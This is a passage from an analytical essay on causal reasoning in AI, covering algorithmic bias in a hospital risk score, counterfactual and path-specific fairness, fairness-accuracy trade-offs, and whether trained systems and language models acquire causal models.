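The developers trained the algorithm to predict a patient's total medical spending in the following year, and it did this well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less. They had fewer operations and specialist visits, and more emergency visits and dialysis. All of them had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues turned to earlier research for other explanations, such as poor transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients.

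The team then trained three new algorithms on the same kind of data, changing only what each one predicted. They tested the algorithms on a third of the patients, whose data they had kept out of training. The table describes the patients each algorithm placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Quantity predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
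|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The manufacturer repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Replacing cost with an index of cost and health cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

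The hospital's doctors made the final decision on most admissions, but they corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have given 29.2%.

### What the mistake was

An article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review presents this as a case of mistaking correlation for causation. It suggests that illness caused higher costs among White patients but in general did not do so among Black patients. The data don't support that reading. Sicker patients cost more in both groups, and they cost more because they were sick. The trouble was that cost has another cause:

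need → cost ← access to care

A difference in cost between two patients reflects a difference in need only if they have similar access to care. Black patients had less access, so their care cost less at the same level of need. The mistake was to treat an accurate prediction of cost as a prediction of need.

The hospitals relied on a second causal assumption, that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most from the programme. They wanted to know whom the programme would help, which is a question about intervention. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that answering it properly would require estimating the programme's effect on each patient. Health systems avoid this by assuming that need predicts benefit. A better measure of need does not test that assumption, and some very sick patients may gain little from an extra nurse.

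This case supports the harm premise but complicates the argument's explanation of the harm. Even with a perfect causal model of medical spending, the algorithm would have ranked the patients in much the same way if its developers had still built it to predict spending. More billing data would only have made the ranking more precise. The repair required people who understood how medical bills arise and who checked the scores against something other than bills, and it did not add a causal model to the algorithm.

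### Leaving out race or sex

The hospital algorithm did not use race as an input, an approach researchers call *fairness through unawareness*. This approach fails when other inputs carry the same information. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) shows that leaving out race can even create unfairness where there was none.

"Counterfactual Fairness" (Kusner et al., 2017) gives the example of a car insurer that cannot observe how aggressively people drive. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. If the insurer sets prices by car colour alone, members of that group pay more even though they are no more likely to have accidents.

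An invented example shows how the correction works. Let A be 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else, with half the drivers in each. Let U be aggressiveness, with the same average in both groups and a variance of 1. Suppose a driver's taste for red is X = A + U and the accident rate is Y = U. An insurer who knows both X and A can subtract A from X, recover U and charge everyone correctly. For an insurer who knows only X, the best linear prediction of Y rises by 0.8 for each unit of X. On average, that insurer charges members of the group 0.8 more than other drivers, although both groups have the same average accident rate.

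Adding race to the hospital algorithm would not have helped in this way, because the distortion came from using cost as the target, and the algorithm's predictions of cost were already about right for both groups. An auditor therefore needs to know where race enters the causal graph before deciding whether a system should use race as an input.

### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner and colleagues propose a test based on a counterfactual. A prediction is fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. Write A for the protected attribute, such as race or sex, X for the other facts about the person and Ŷ for the prediction. *Counterfactual fairness* requires, for every possible prediction y and every other group a′, that

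P(Ŷ<sub>A←a</sub> = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ<sub>A←a′</sub> = y | X = x, A = a)

The subscript A←a′ means setting the attribute to a′ in the causal model and recalculating everything the attribute affects. For example, if an applicant's sex affected her exam results, those results have to change along with the word "woman" on her application. A prediction passes the test if it uses only things that the attribute does not affect, such as aggressiveness in the insurance example.

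The test applies to each individual. A weaker rule would require only that changing everyone's race leave the average prediction unchanged. As Kusner and colleagues point out, a system could satisfy that rule while discriminating strongly against half the population and in favour of the other half.

They tried the idea on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools, where the task was to predict first-year grades. They believed that race and sex had affected the students' college grades, entrance exam scores and first-year grades, so they could not safely use any of the recorded facts directly. In one solution, they estimated each student's college grade and exam score from race and sex alone, subtracted these estimates from the real values and used what remained to make the prediction. The typical error was 0.918, compared with 0.873 for a model that used everything and 0.894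 for one that left out only race and sex. When they changed the race of simulated students, the predictions of both ordinary models shifted, but changing sex had little effect on the predictions because sex hardly affected scores in the fitted model.

The simulation assumes that their causal model is correct, and the subtraction assumes that none of the average difference in scores between racial groups should count for or against a student. Even experiments generally cannot verify counterfactual assumptions like these, so Kusner and colleagues recommend treating such a model as provisional and revising it if new measurements contradict it.

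### Three paths to a job

Counterfactual fairness forbids every influence of the protected attribute, however indirect. Other researchers want to forbid some influences and allow others. A deliberately absurd example that Jonas Peters gave Communications of the ACM helps show the difference. Suppose people with longer hair, who tend to be women, do better in a certain job, but neither hair length nor sex affects performance. Hiring by hair length would then be unfair to men and to short-haired women, and bad for the employer too.

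Turn the example round, so that an employer's scoring system favours men, and add a qualification that really does improve performance. Sex can now affect the score in three ways:

- **Direct path:** sex → score
- **Path through the qualification:** sex → qualification → score
- **Proxy path:** sex → hair length → score

Suppose the system gives 5 points for being a man, 10 for the qualification and 4 for short hair. Among the applicants, 60% of men and 40% of women have the qualification, and 90% of men and 30% of women have short hair. The average scores depend on which of these three attributes the employer lets the system use.

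| What counts towards the score | Men | Women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, qualification and hair | 14.6 | 5.2 | 9.4 |
| Qualification and hair | 9.6 | 5.2 | 4.4 |
| Qualification only | 6 | 4 | 2 |

The original gap of 9.4 consists of 5 points from the direct path, 2 from the qualification and 2.4 from hair. Deleting sex removes only the 5 points. If the employer then retrained the system on the old scores, the gap would be larger than in the second row of the table, because the system would give hair more weight as a substitute for the missing information.

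*Path-specific discrimination* is an effect of the protected attribute along a path judged unfair. To test for it in one woman's case, we keep her qualification fixed and change her sex along the other two paths. A qualified woman with long hair scores 10 under the original system. As a man with the same qualification, she would have scored at least 15, and 19 with short hair, so the system discriminated against her. A system that counts only the qualification passes this test but fails counterfactual fairness, because sex still affects who gets the qualification.

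Even when a path is allowed, Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, require the attribute's effect on the prediction along that path to equal its effect on the real outcome along the same path. If the qualification improves performance by 10 points, the system may not award 20 points for it, because that would double the gap the qualification produces.

### Choosing which paths to allow

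An experiment could show whether hair length affects performance, and whether the qualification does is also a factual question. Suppose everyone agrees that the qualification affects performance. Women may hold it less often because the only college that teaches the subject used to turn them away, because the employer offered the training mainly to men, or because fewer women wanted to study it. The graph has the same arrow from sex to qualification in all three cases, but many people would blame the employer in the second case and excuse it in the third.

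*Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) gives the influence of gender on a student's choice of subject as a case where one may want to allow some forms of discrimination and forbid others. A causal model can express that choice precisely, but someone has to make the choice on moral grounds. American employment law leaves room for a similar choice. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a practice that produces a large gap between groups can be unlawful, but an employer may defend it as a business necessity. Courts therefore have to weigh a practice's usefulness against the gap it produces, and a causal graph doesn't determine how much weight each should get.

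In *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025) use a "fictitious and normatively desired" world, in which protected attributes have no effect on the outcome. They note that some effects can remain if society's norms permit them. They trace this idea to Aristotle's principle that fairness means treating equals equally and unequals unequally. To apply the principle, one has to decide which people count as equals for the task at hand.

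### Can one change a person's sex and nothing else?

Issa Kohler-Hausmann, a legal scholar, and Lily Hu, a philosopher, raise the more basic objection that race and sex are not separate causes in the way these graphs require. A causal model assumes that one can change one arrow without changing the others. It must therefore treat sex as a trait that a person has independently of society, and the social consequences of sex as further facts that could have been different. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that many of these supposed effects are part of what it means to be a woman or a man in a given society. Similarly, being a bishop in chess doesn't cause a piece to move diagonally, because moving diagonally is part of what makes it a bishop.

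This creates a dilemma in asking how an employer would have treated a woman had she been a man. If "sex" means only a bodily trait or a letter on a form, the question leaves out the social meaning that makes sex discrimination wrong. If it includes that meaning, her upbringing, her career and what others expected of her would also have to change, and it is unclear in what sense the man in the comparison is still the same applicant.

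Kusner and colleagues had already defended treating race and sex as causes in their 2017 paper. They regard a change of race in a model as shorthand for many more specific changes, each of which might be possible alone even if nobody could make them all together. They add that people can claim unfairness is real only if a plausible chain of causes links race to the outcome. This is a good answer to the complaint that nobody can manipulate a person's race, but a weaker one to Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, who do not deny that racism has effects but doubt that anyone can separate race from those effects.

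A more modest reply is to change something narrower than race. Experimenters can send out job applications that are identical except for the name, which changes the race an employer perceives. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, recommend experiments like this but warn that race is a complex concept and few aspects of it are as easy to change as a name. The experiments can therefore underestimate discrimination.

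The objection matters most for counterfactual fairness in its full form, where one has to imagine a whole life lived as a member of another group. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that even someone who accepts this approach must first say which counterfactual worlds are relevant and what makes one of them close to the actual world. The objection matters less for the proxy path in the hiring example, since the employer can change the entry for hair length without deciding what it is to be a woman. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the health of real patients who had the same score, so they did not have to imagine any patient as a member of another race.

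### Fairness and accuracy

Developers would have a reason to resist fairness if it always made predictions less accurate. Researchers disagree about whether causal methods remove this conflict. Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2025) argue in *Causality Is Key to Understand and Balance Multiple Goals in Trustworthy ML* that they can, because a causal model separates legitimate predictors from discriminatory ones. But Plečko and Bareinboim conclude that fairness and accuracy are "almost always in tension" from a causal point of view.

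Plečko and Bareinboim are right that, on the same data, the best model without a fairness constraint predicts at least as well as the best model with one. In their simplest example, half the people have the protected attribute, which has a direct effect of size α on the outcome. Removing that effect from the predictions narrows the gap between the groups by α and raises the mean squared error by α²/2. Removing a small direct effect therefore adds very little error, but doubling the effect quadruples the added error.

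They also considered a hypothetical government tool that sets salaries, using American census data from 2018. Removing an effect of gender never made the predictions more accurate. Removing the indirect effect, which ran through family status, education and type of work, reduced accuracy the most. Removing the direct effect narrowed the gap the most for each unit of accuracy lost.

Leininger and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion because they measure accuracy differently. They adjust the data to approximate the fair world described earlier and measure predictions against the outcomes people would have had there. In their simulations, and on American mortgage data, imposing fairness on the adjusted data did not make predictions less accurate.

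The same adjustment removes a conflict between two statistical definitions of fairness, which became well known through a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores a prisoner's risk of reoffending. *Equalised odds* requires that people with the same real outcome be equally likely to get a given prediction, whatever their group. *Calibration* requires that people with the same prediction be equally likely to have a given real outcome, whatever their group. The news organisation ProPublica showed that COMPAS violated equalised odds, and Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that the score was calibrated. Except in special cases, a score can satisfy both definitions only if its predictions are perfect or the outcome is equally common in both groups. In the fair world of Leininger and colleagues, the outcome is equally common by definition. That resolves the conflict only for someone who accepts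 that the real-world difference between the groups comes entirely from discrimination and faulty data.

The two results are compatible because accuracy falls when measured against the recorded outcome but need not fall against a corrected one. The hospital study shows this with real patients. The algorithm that predicted chronic conditions was worse than the cost algorithm at finding expensive patients but better at finding sick ones, and it selected more Black patients. Predicting cost less accurately was no loss to the programme's patients, because cost had been the wrong target.

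The conflict is harder to avoid when the recorded outcome is what the decision-maker cares about. Kusner and colleagues describe a borrower who defaults on a loan because a prejudiced employer refused to hire her. In a fair world she would have had the job and repaid the money. A bank that lends to her on that basis may be treating her justly, but she still doesn't have the job and will owe money she cannot repay.

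## What it means for an AI system to have a causal model

The hospital algorithm did harm because its developers had given it the wrong target. The learning premise is that systems trained on records have a different failing, because they learn only associations and so have no causal model. Whether that is true depends on what "having a causal model" means.

### Four meanings of the phrase

People who ask whether a system has a causal model may have any of four things in mind. A system that rates the risk of pneumonia patients could illustrate each of them:

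- **An explicit graph.** The system stores the arrows between asthma, intensive care and survival, with their strengths, and computes the results of interventions from them.
- **Recited facts.** The system writes that asthmatics with pneumonia often survive because hospitals send them to intensive care. The sentence is true, however the system came to produce it.
- **Adaptive behaviour.** Someone tells the system that the intensive care unit has closed, and it starts to rate asthmatics as high-risk patients.
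- **An internal representation.** Some pattern of numbers inside a neural network stands for the care a patient will get. Changing that pattern changes the predicted risk in the way that changing the care would change the real risk.

A system can have one of these without the others. A program with an explicit graph will adapt badly if the graph is wrong. A language model may state the fact about asthmatics correctly and still give the same advice after the unit closes. In principle, a system could adapt correctly by looking up answers in a very long list, without containing anything like a graph. Adaptive behaviour matters most to the patient, whose safety depends on whether the advice is right when the care changes.

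### Text that already contains the answers

Judea Pearl argues that learning from data alone stays at the level of association, because different causal models can produce identical observations. More data or a larger network therefore cannot help a system choose between them. The causal hierarchy theorem rests on the same fact. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) quotes Pearl on the large language and image models of the time: "These models are castles in the air. They have no foundations whatsoever."

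The argument is sound for a table of patient records, but text is different because people write down what they know about causes. Zečević and colleagues give the example of altitude and temperature. A researcher could measure both in many places and, with suitable assumptions, infer that altitude affects temperature. A language model can get the same fact from an encyclopedia article.

Their other example is a well-known correlation (r = 0.791) between how much chocolate a country eats per head and how many Nobel laureates it has. They suggest national wealth as the common cause. In a simplified version, three fair coins are flipped for each country. The first makes the country rich or poor. A rich country eats a lot of chocolate if the second coin lands heads, and has many laureates if the third does. A poor country has neither. Among countries that eat a lot of chocolate, half have many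 laureates. But if somebody made every country eat a lot of chocolate, only a quarter would have many laureates, the same share as before.

A reader cannot tell from the figures on chocolate and laureates alone which of these numbers answers the question about intervention. Once told that wealth affects both, and that neither affects the other, a reader who knows the overall share can correctly answer "a quarter" without running an experiment. Zečević and colleagues call a causal model *meta* if its observable data can answer questions about interventions in another causal model, as a description of the graph does here. They call this a "loop hole" in the hierarchy theorem. The theorem still holds, because it rules out causal conclusions from observation without added assumptions, and here the text supplies those assumptions.

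Zečević and colleagues conjecture that a language model answers a causal question correctly only if its training text contained the fact and giving that answer was the best way to reduce the training error. They call such models "causal parrots". Since the training text also contains false claims about causes, the conjecture would explain why the models are sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

The conjecture is hard to test. To prove it, researchers would have to identify the source of the causal facts in the training text and show that the correct answers minimised the error. Zečević and colleagues consider both infeasible or nearly so. They tested only whether the models of the time gave correct answers, and wrong answers could equally come from a general weakness in reasoning.

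One of their own tests is hard to explain as recitation. They asked GPT-4 six questions about chains of causes among invented things called Quab, Blaong and Wahrg, and it answered all of them correctly. It could not have looked up the answers in an encyclopedia. The training text does contain many examples of the general pattern, in which one thing causes a second and the second causes a third. But if applying a general pattern to new cases counts as recitation, it is unclear what reasoning would add.

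*Causal Parrots* also defines a causal system in a way that is hard to reconcile with its conclusion. A system counts as causal with respect to a question if it can answer with the right fact about an intervention, and Zečević and colleagues say that the fact's origin does not matter. By that standard, a parrot is causal for every question it has learned to answer. Its weakness would show only on questions that nobody has written about. That is still a serious weakness in an adviser, because the person asking usually can't tell whether theirs is one of those questions.

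### Would causal reasoning amount to understanding?

The computer scientist Mark Bishop rejects Pearl's diagnosis that the trouble with AI is that it cannot handle causes. In *Artificial Intelligence Is Stupid and Causal Reasoning Will Not Fix It* (2021), he argues that computers only compute, and that computation cannot produce understanding of anything, including causes.

Bishop draws on John Searle's "Chinese room", among other arguments. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book. People pass him questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to produce answers so good that they take him for a Chinese speaker. Searle concludes that the man doesn't understand what he writes, and neither would a computer running the same rules. A rule book that included causal graphs and the do-operator might improve the man's answers about medicine, but he still wouldn't know that they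 were about medicine.

Zečević and colleagues call Searle's argument essentially the same as their own, apart from the probabilities. But their parrot conjecture predicts mistakes on causal questions that the training text does not cover, whereas Searle's argument predicts none, because he assumes the room's answers are excellent.

Even if Bishop's claim is true, it does little to support the ethical argument, because the action premise requires only knowledge of what the available options would bring about. If an adviser always gives the right answer about a drug, the patient is no worse off for the adviser's lack of inner understanding. Bishop's point gives no reason to expect bad advice, though it could matter to whether a machine deserves blame, since blame depends on what an agent believed or should have believed.

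### Learning to experiment from other people's experiments

Pearl's argument applies to a learner that can only observe. But many records describe experiments, and a system could learn from them how to run its own. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) compares this to a person who learns to be a scientist by reading a textbook of past experiments and then makes new discoveries.

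In their formal argument, the records show an expert dealing with many different systems of variables. Each time, the expert first sets every variable in turn and watches what happens to the others, then uses the results to reach some goal. The first stage is a fixed routine, so a learner can copy it. Carrying out the routine on a new system gives the learner all the information it needs about that system's causes. The learner still has to use that information well, but the hierarchy theorem doesn't rule this out.

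To test this in practice, Lampinen and colleagues built a simulated world with five variables, A to E. Every episode had a new causal graph. The agent (a system that chooses actions to reach a goal) had five steps to experiment, and then had to make one variable as large as possible. The researchers trained it only to imitate an expert's recorded actions, and they left out of the training data every graph in which D affected E, even indirectly. They then tested the agent on graphs in which D had the strongest influence on E or lay on the path of the strongest influence.

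The agent earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices matched the expert's significantly better than those of four simpler rules, two of which relied on correlations alone. In a larger world with ten variables, a cue marked five as relevant, and the agent experimented on the right five even when that combination had never appeared in training. Lampinen and colleagues also report that Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text, could apply experimental strategies to new cases, but it needed a few worked examples in its prompt, with explanations and reasoning.

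These results count against a strong version of the parrot thesis. Willig and colleagues had earlier written that we should not expect language models to generalise at all in their handling of causes. But the agent in the simulation learned how to find out what causes what, and it still had to intervene during the test. Observation alone was not enough when Lampinen and colleagues tried it. A medical chatbot that has read about thousands of drug trials may know how to design one, but it can't randomly assign its users to different drugs during a conversation.

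The expert in these records also had no information about each graph except what came from experiments that the learner could see. Imitation becomes much less reliable when the expert has information that is missing from the records.

### The prize and the frog

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, use a game to show what can go wrong. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and each arrangement is equally likely. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records don't include what the expert knew beforehand.

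The model learns from these records that the expert opens each box half the time and that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize. Both are correct and reliable for predicting the expert's next game.

Now let the model play in the expert's place. It does not know where the prize is, so it copies the expert's frequencies and picks a box at random, say box 1. If it then treats its own pick as it would treat the expert's, Bayes' rule gives

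P(prize in 1 | picks 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

The 1 and the 0 are the probabilities that the *expert* would pick box 1 if the prize were in box 1 and box 2, respectively. The model now assigns probability 1 to winning, and it would have done the same if it had picked box 2. The correct probability is ½, because a random pick carries no information about where the prize is. Ortega and colleagues call this error *self-delusion*.

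The location of the prize is a confounder in the expert's games, since it affects both the expert's choice and what the expert finds. When the model picks at random, the location no longer affects the choice. The correct calculation treats the pick as an intervention and uses the adjustment formula, as in the kidney stone example:

P(wins | do(picks 1)) = 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = ½

The records alone do not justify this correction. If a host put the prize into whichever box the player opened first, the records would look the same, but the pick would cause the prize to be there, and the model's prediction of a certain win would be correct.

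The same error could occur in medicine. A model might imitate the doctors in Bareinboim and colleagues' invented example without seeing any patient's blood pressure. If it reasoned as though the doctors had written its prescriptions, it would expect the patients it treated to survive as often as the doctors' patients did, but most would die.

Feedback from the results does not always correct the error. Ortega and colleagues simulated a row of five slot machines, where the best pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which machine is best and plays it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. If an imitator plays machine 3 and wins nothing, the loss should divide the odds that machine 3 is the best, rather than machine 1, by three, because the best machine fails to pay 25% of the time and the others 75%. But if the imitator also counts its own choice as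 evidence, it multiplies those odds by six, because the expert would be six times as likely to choose machine 3 if it were the best. Together, the choice and the loss double the odds that machine 3 is the best.

In three sample runs of twenty rounds, the imitator that made this mistake settled on the wrong machine twice. In one run, it played machine 3 in nineteen of the twenty rounds and won only five times. When Ortega and colleagues treated the choices as interventions, the imitator tried more machines and settled on the best one in all three runs.

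A language model has a similar problem when it writes, because its own words are added to the text it predicts from in the same form as a person's words. Ortega and colleagues imagine a restaurant's ordering system that says cheeseburgers are on the menu. The customer says the menu has tacos, and the system agrees, but it goes back to cheeseburgers when the customer asks again. The error will be small if the customer's words reveal most of what the system needs to know, but it can be large if they are ambiguous and the system cannot gather more information.

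Ortega and colleagues propose a remedy called *counterfactual teaching*. During training, the model makes its own choices, and after each one the expert shows what the expert would have done at that point. The trainers then adjust the model towards the expert's choice. The expert has to be present throughout because stored demonstrations are generally not enough. Once the model makes a different choice from the recorded one, the record no longer shows what would have happened next. Another record that begins with the model's choice may come from a game in which the prize was in the other box. Collecting more games does not solve this problem, so researchers who rely on stored demonstrations have to add an assumption about what the expert knew.

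### Recovering a causal model from decisions

Besides asking what a system can learn from its training data, we can ask what a system that already performs well must have learned. Pearl has argued that human-level AI is impossible without causal reasoning, yet many systems cope with new tasks without being given a causal model. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, prove that systems that cope well enough with new tasks must have learned a causal model, at least in the sense that an observer could reconstruct it from their decisions.

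In Richens and Everitt's theorem, a *policy* is a rule that determines an agent's decision from what the agent observes. *Regret* is the amount by which the policy's average score falls short of the best possible average. A *distribution shift* is a change in the world between the training data and the cases the agent meets later. The theorem covers shifts that somebody could produce by intervening, such as fixing a variable at one value, raising all its values by the same amount, or choosing at random among several such interventions.

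If an agent has no regret under any of these shifts, then in almost all cases its policies determine the complete causal graph of the variables that affect its score, together with the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. If its regret is small but not zero, they determine an approximate model. The errors in the model's probabilities grow in proportion to the regret, and its graph may lack some of the weaker arrows. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that a good enough causal model is sufficient to find low-regret policies under such shifts.

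In the proof, an observer presents the system with carefully chosen situations and looks for the point at which its decision changes. Suppose the system must decide whether to flag a hospital patient as infected. Flagging an infected patient scores 3 points more than not flagging, and flagging an uninfected patient scores 1 point less. The observer wants to find p, the probability of infection if ward staff fit a catheter (a tube that drains the bladder). The observer can see only the system's decisions, and the system has no information about the patient except what the observer provides.

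The observer describes two possible interventions. With probability q, the ward has fitted a catheter and done nothing else. Otherwise, it has fitted a catheter and also made sure that the patient has no infection. The average advantage of flagging is

q(3p − (1 − p)) − (1 − q) = 4pq − 1

When q is 0, there is certainly no infection, and the system should not flag. As the observer raises q, flagging becomes the better choice once q passes 1/(4p). If the system changes its decision at q = 0.5, then p must be 0.5. (If p is below a quarter, the system never flags, and the observer has to use a certain infection in place of a certain absence of one.)

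The observer then repeats the procedure for patients who do not get a catheter. If the decision now changes at q = 0.625, the probability of infection without a catheter is 0.4. The observer can therefore tell from the system's decisions alone that catheters raise the risk of infection from 40% to 50%. The observer can recover the rest of the graph by varying the interventions and working backwards from the variables that directly affect the score.

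"Almost all" excludes finely balanced cases. For example, a variable might change how widely an outcome varies without changing its average. If only the average affects the best decision, the agent's policy will not reveal that variable's influence.

Richens and Everitt apply the theorem to a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received an unfamiliar treatment. The doctor is expected to make good decisions from the first day, without trying things at random. A doctor who can do this across a wide enough range of such changes must know how treatments affect diseases and how diseases produce symptoms. The same is true of any medical AI that does equally well.

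### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem requires an agent that copes with a very large set of shifts, including shifts in variables it cannot observe. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent that copes with fewer shifts would still reveal part of a causal model, but they do not prove how much.

In their analysis, the agent is also told which shift has occurred. This does not weaken the conclusion, because coping with an unannounced shift is harder and so requires at least as much knowledge. But it limits what a test can show, since a hospital system might respond correctly when told that intensive care has closed and still fail in practice because nobody tells it.

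A more serious restriction is that the agent's decision must not affect any part of the environment that affects its score. Flagging a patient meets this condition if the score depends only on the flag and whether the patient is infected. Treating the patient violates it, because treatment changes the patient's health, which affects the score. The theorem therefore covers diagnosis and prediction but not most of the actions that raise ethical questions. Richens and Everitt expect it to extend to those actions, since they use the restriction mainly to simplify the proofs.

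The recovered model also belongs to the second level of Pearl's hierarchy, so it does not generally determine the answers to counterfactual questions. Richens and Everitt suggest that such models could support formal definitions of harm and intention. That seems too strong for harm to individuals, which depends on counterfactuals, as the example of two treatments with the same survival rate showed.

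The theorem shows that the agent's policy holds the same information as an approximate causal model, but not that the agent contains anything like a graph. A long enough list of policies, one for each shift, would hold the same information. Evidence about what is inside a system has to come from examining its internals. Richens and Everitt cite a study by Kenneth Li and colleagues, which found that a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello had developed an internal representation of the board. When the researchers altered that representation, the predicted moves changed to match the altered board, even for positions unlike any in the training data. This is good evidence of an internal representation, though Othello's rules are far simpler than the causes of disease.

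Finally, the theorem describes what a robust agent must have learned, but does not guarantee that training will produce one. Suppose a system has learned from records exactly how often fever and flu occur together. Someone then tells it that every patient has taken a drug that lowers fever. The drug would reduce the number of flu cases if fever caused flu, but not if flu caused fever. To predict flu cases after this change, the system needs to know which is true, and it cannot determine this from the records without further assumptions. Pearl's argument therefore still limits how robust agents can arise. Their training data must include interventions, causal statements or something else that distinguishes between the possible graphs.

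### Goals that take many steps

A second theorem, from *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), covers agents whose actions do change the world. The environment moves from state to state, with probabilities that depend on the agent's action. The paper calls an approximation of these probabilities a *world model*. It predicts what would happen next if the agent took a given action, which is the kind of knowledge the action premise requires.

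The agent receives goals made up of several subgoals in order, such as reaching one place and then another. The *depth* n is the largest number of subgoals in a sequence. The *failure rate* δ measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible chance of success. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, an observer can estimate it from the agent's policy with an error of at most

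√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a probability of one half and a failure rate of 10%, the error is at most about 0.11 at depth 50 and about 0.02 at depth 1,000. An agent that can carry out long plans must therefore have learned fairly accurately what its actions do, even if it often fails.

This proof also relies on forcing a choice. Suppose the observer wants to know how often a robot's attempt to open a door succeeds. The robot gets a goal that it can meet either by pressing a red button and then succeeding at most k times in 20 attempts, or by pressing a blue button and then succeeding more than k times. Its choice of button shows which result it is more likely to achieve. If attempts succeed 35% of the time, the best policy is to press blue when k is 6 or less and red when k is 7 or more. The observer therefore estimates the success rate as 7/20, or 0.35.

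The result does not hold for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can be optimal even though its policy contains no information about the probabilities. They also tested agents in a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents violated the theorem's assumptions because they failed completely at some goals. The researchers could still recover a world model, and its average error fell as the agents became able to pursue longer goals.

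A world model of this kind contains less causal knowledge than the graph recovered by Richens and Everitt. It describes the effects of the agent's own actions, but it need not show whether one feature of a situation causes another at the same moment. An agent may therefore pursue many new goals successfully in a familiar environment yet fail to adapt when somebody changes it. Richens and colleagues also say that their theorem does not show whether the agent uses the model to plan.

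The 2025 proof assumes that the agent never chooses at random and can see the full state of the environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. For agents that choose at random, the estimate is less accurate, and the failure rate has to be below one half. An agent that tosses a coin between the red and blue buttons, and then does as well as possible, will always have at least half the best chance of success, so it would meet a looser standard even though its choice reveals nothing about the door.

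The extension to partial observation is weaker than it sounds. It holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the real state of the environment, and the agent can reach a goal without being able to tell that it has. There is also no penalty for delay, so after its first move the agent can wander at random until it has made enough attempts. It only needs to know which result is more likely. Cifuentes points out that the theorem might be false if delay were penalized, and that an agent whose goals refer only to what it can observe may not need to know the true probabilities.

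### Competence in familiar conditions

In these theorems, the evidence for a system's knowledge is its competence across many shifts or many long goals. Most evidence about working systems is much narrower, like the test of the pneumonia model, in which every patient had received the usual care. In such a test, a system with only the right associations could make the same predictions as one with the right causal model.

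If developers have tested a system only in familiar conditions, it would be equally wrong to conclude that it has no causal model, since the theorems don't apply to it. Even a failure under changed conditions is not conclusive, because a system can have an accurate world model and plan badly with it, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge. Such a failure does show that users cannot rely on the system under that change.

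A system trained on records can therefore acquire causal knowledge, because text can state causal facts and records of experiments can teach a system how to experiment. The learning premise is false if it denies this, but it is right about measurements and outcomes alone, which cannot supply causal knowledge without added assumptions. High accuracy on more cases of the same kind is no evidence that a system has causal knowledge. A better test would be to tell the system that the hospital will now treat asthmatics at home and see whether its estimate of their risk goes up. Nobody could have run that test on the pneumonia model, because it had no variable for care.

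## What tests of current language models show

Researchers can test the learning premise on language models by asking them causal questions. Zhijing Jin and colleagues introduced two early tests, CLadder and Corr2Cause, in 2023. CLadder's questions give a causal graph and all the probabilities needed to calculate an answer, while Corr2Cause tests whether a model can tell which causal conclusions follow from a set of correlations. The models of 2023 struggled with both, but *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports that six leading models of 2026 scored between 77% and 86% on CounterBench, a later test in the same formal style.

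A typical formal question concerns a husband who sets the alarm on 77% of days. It rings 76% of the time when he sets it and 26% of the time when he doesn't. The question is whether the alarm is more likely to ring than to stay silent. It is, because the probability that it rings is 0.76 × 0.77 + 0.26 × 0.23 = 0.645. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (Dettki, Wu and Rehder, 2026) points out that such questions mainly test whether a model can apply statistical rules. People asking for advice rarely supply a graph or a table of probabilities, so newer tests use ordinary language.

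### Three questions about one passage

*METER* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of 4,145 short passages with three multiple-choice questions. The first is about a cause or effect that the passage states or implies, the second is about what a new action would bring about, and the third is about what would have happened if some past event had been different. These questions match Pearl's levels only loosely, because his first level is association, whereas the first question here is about causation already described in the passage.

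To stop models from answering from memory, Li and colleagues showed three AI systems each pair of events without its passage and kept only the pairs that all three classified as having no inherent causal link. Each question has five options, so random guessing would average 20%. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from models given no worked examples.

| | Cause or effect in the text | New action | Changed past |
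|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.8 | 92.8 | 91.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5 | 81.9 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5 | 93.0 | 82.2 | 72.1 |
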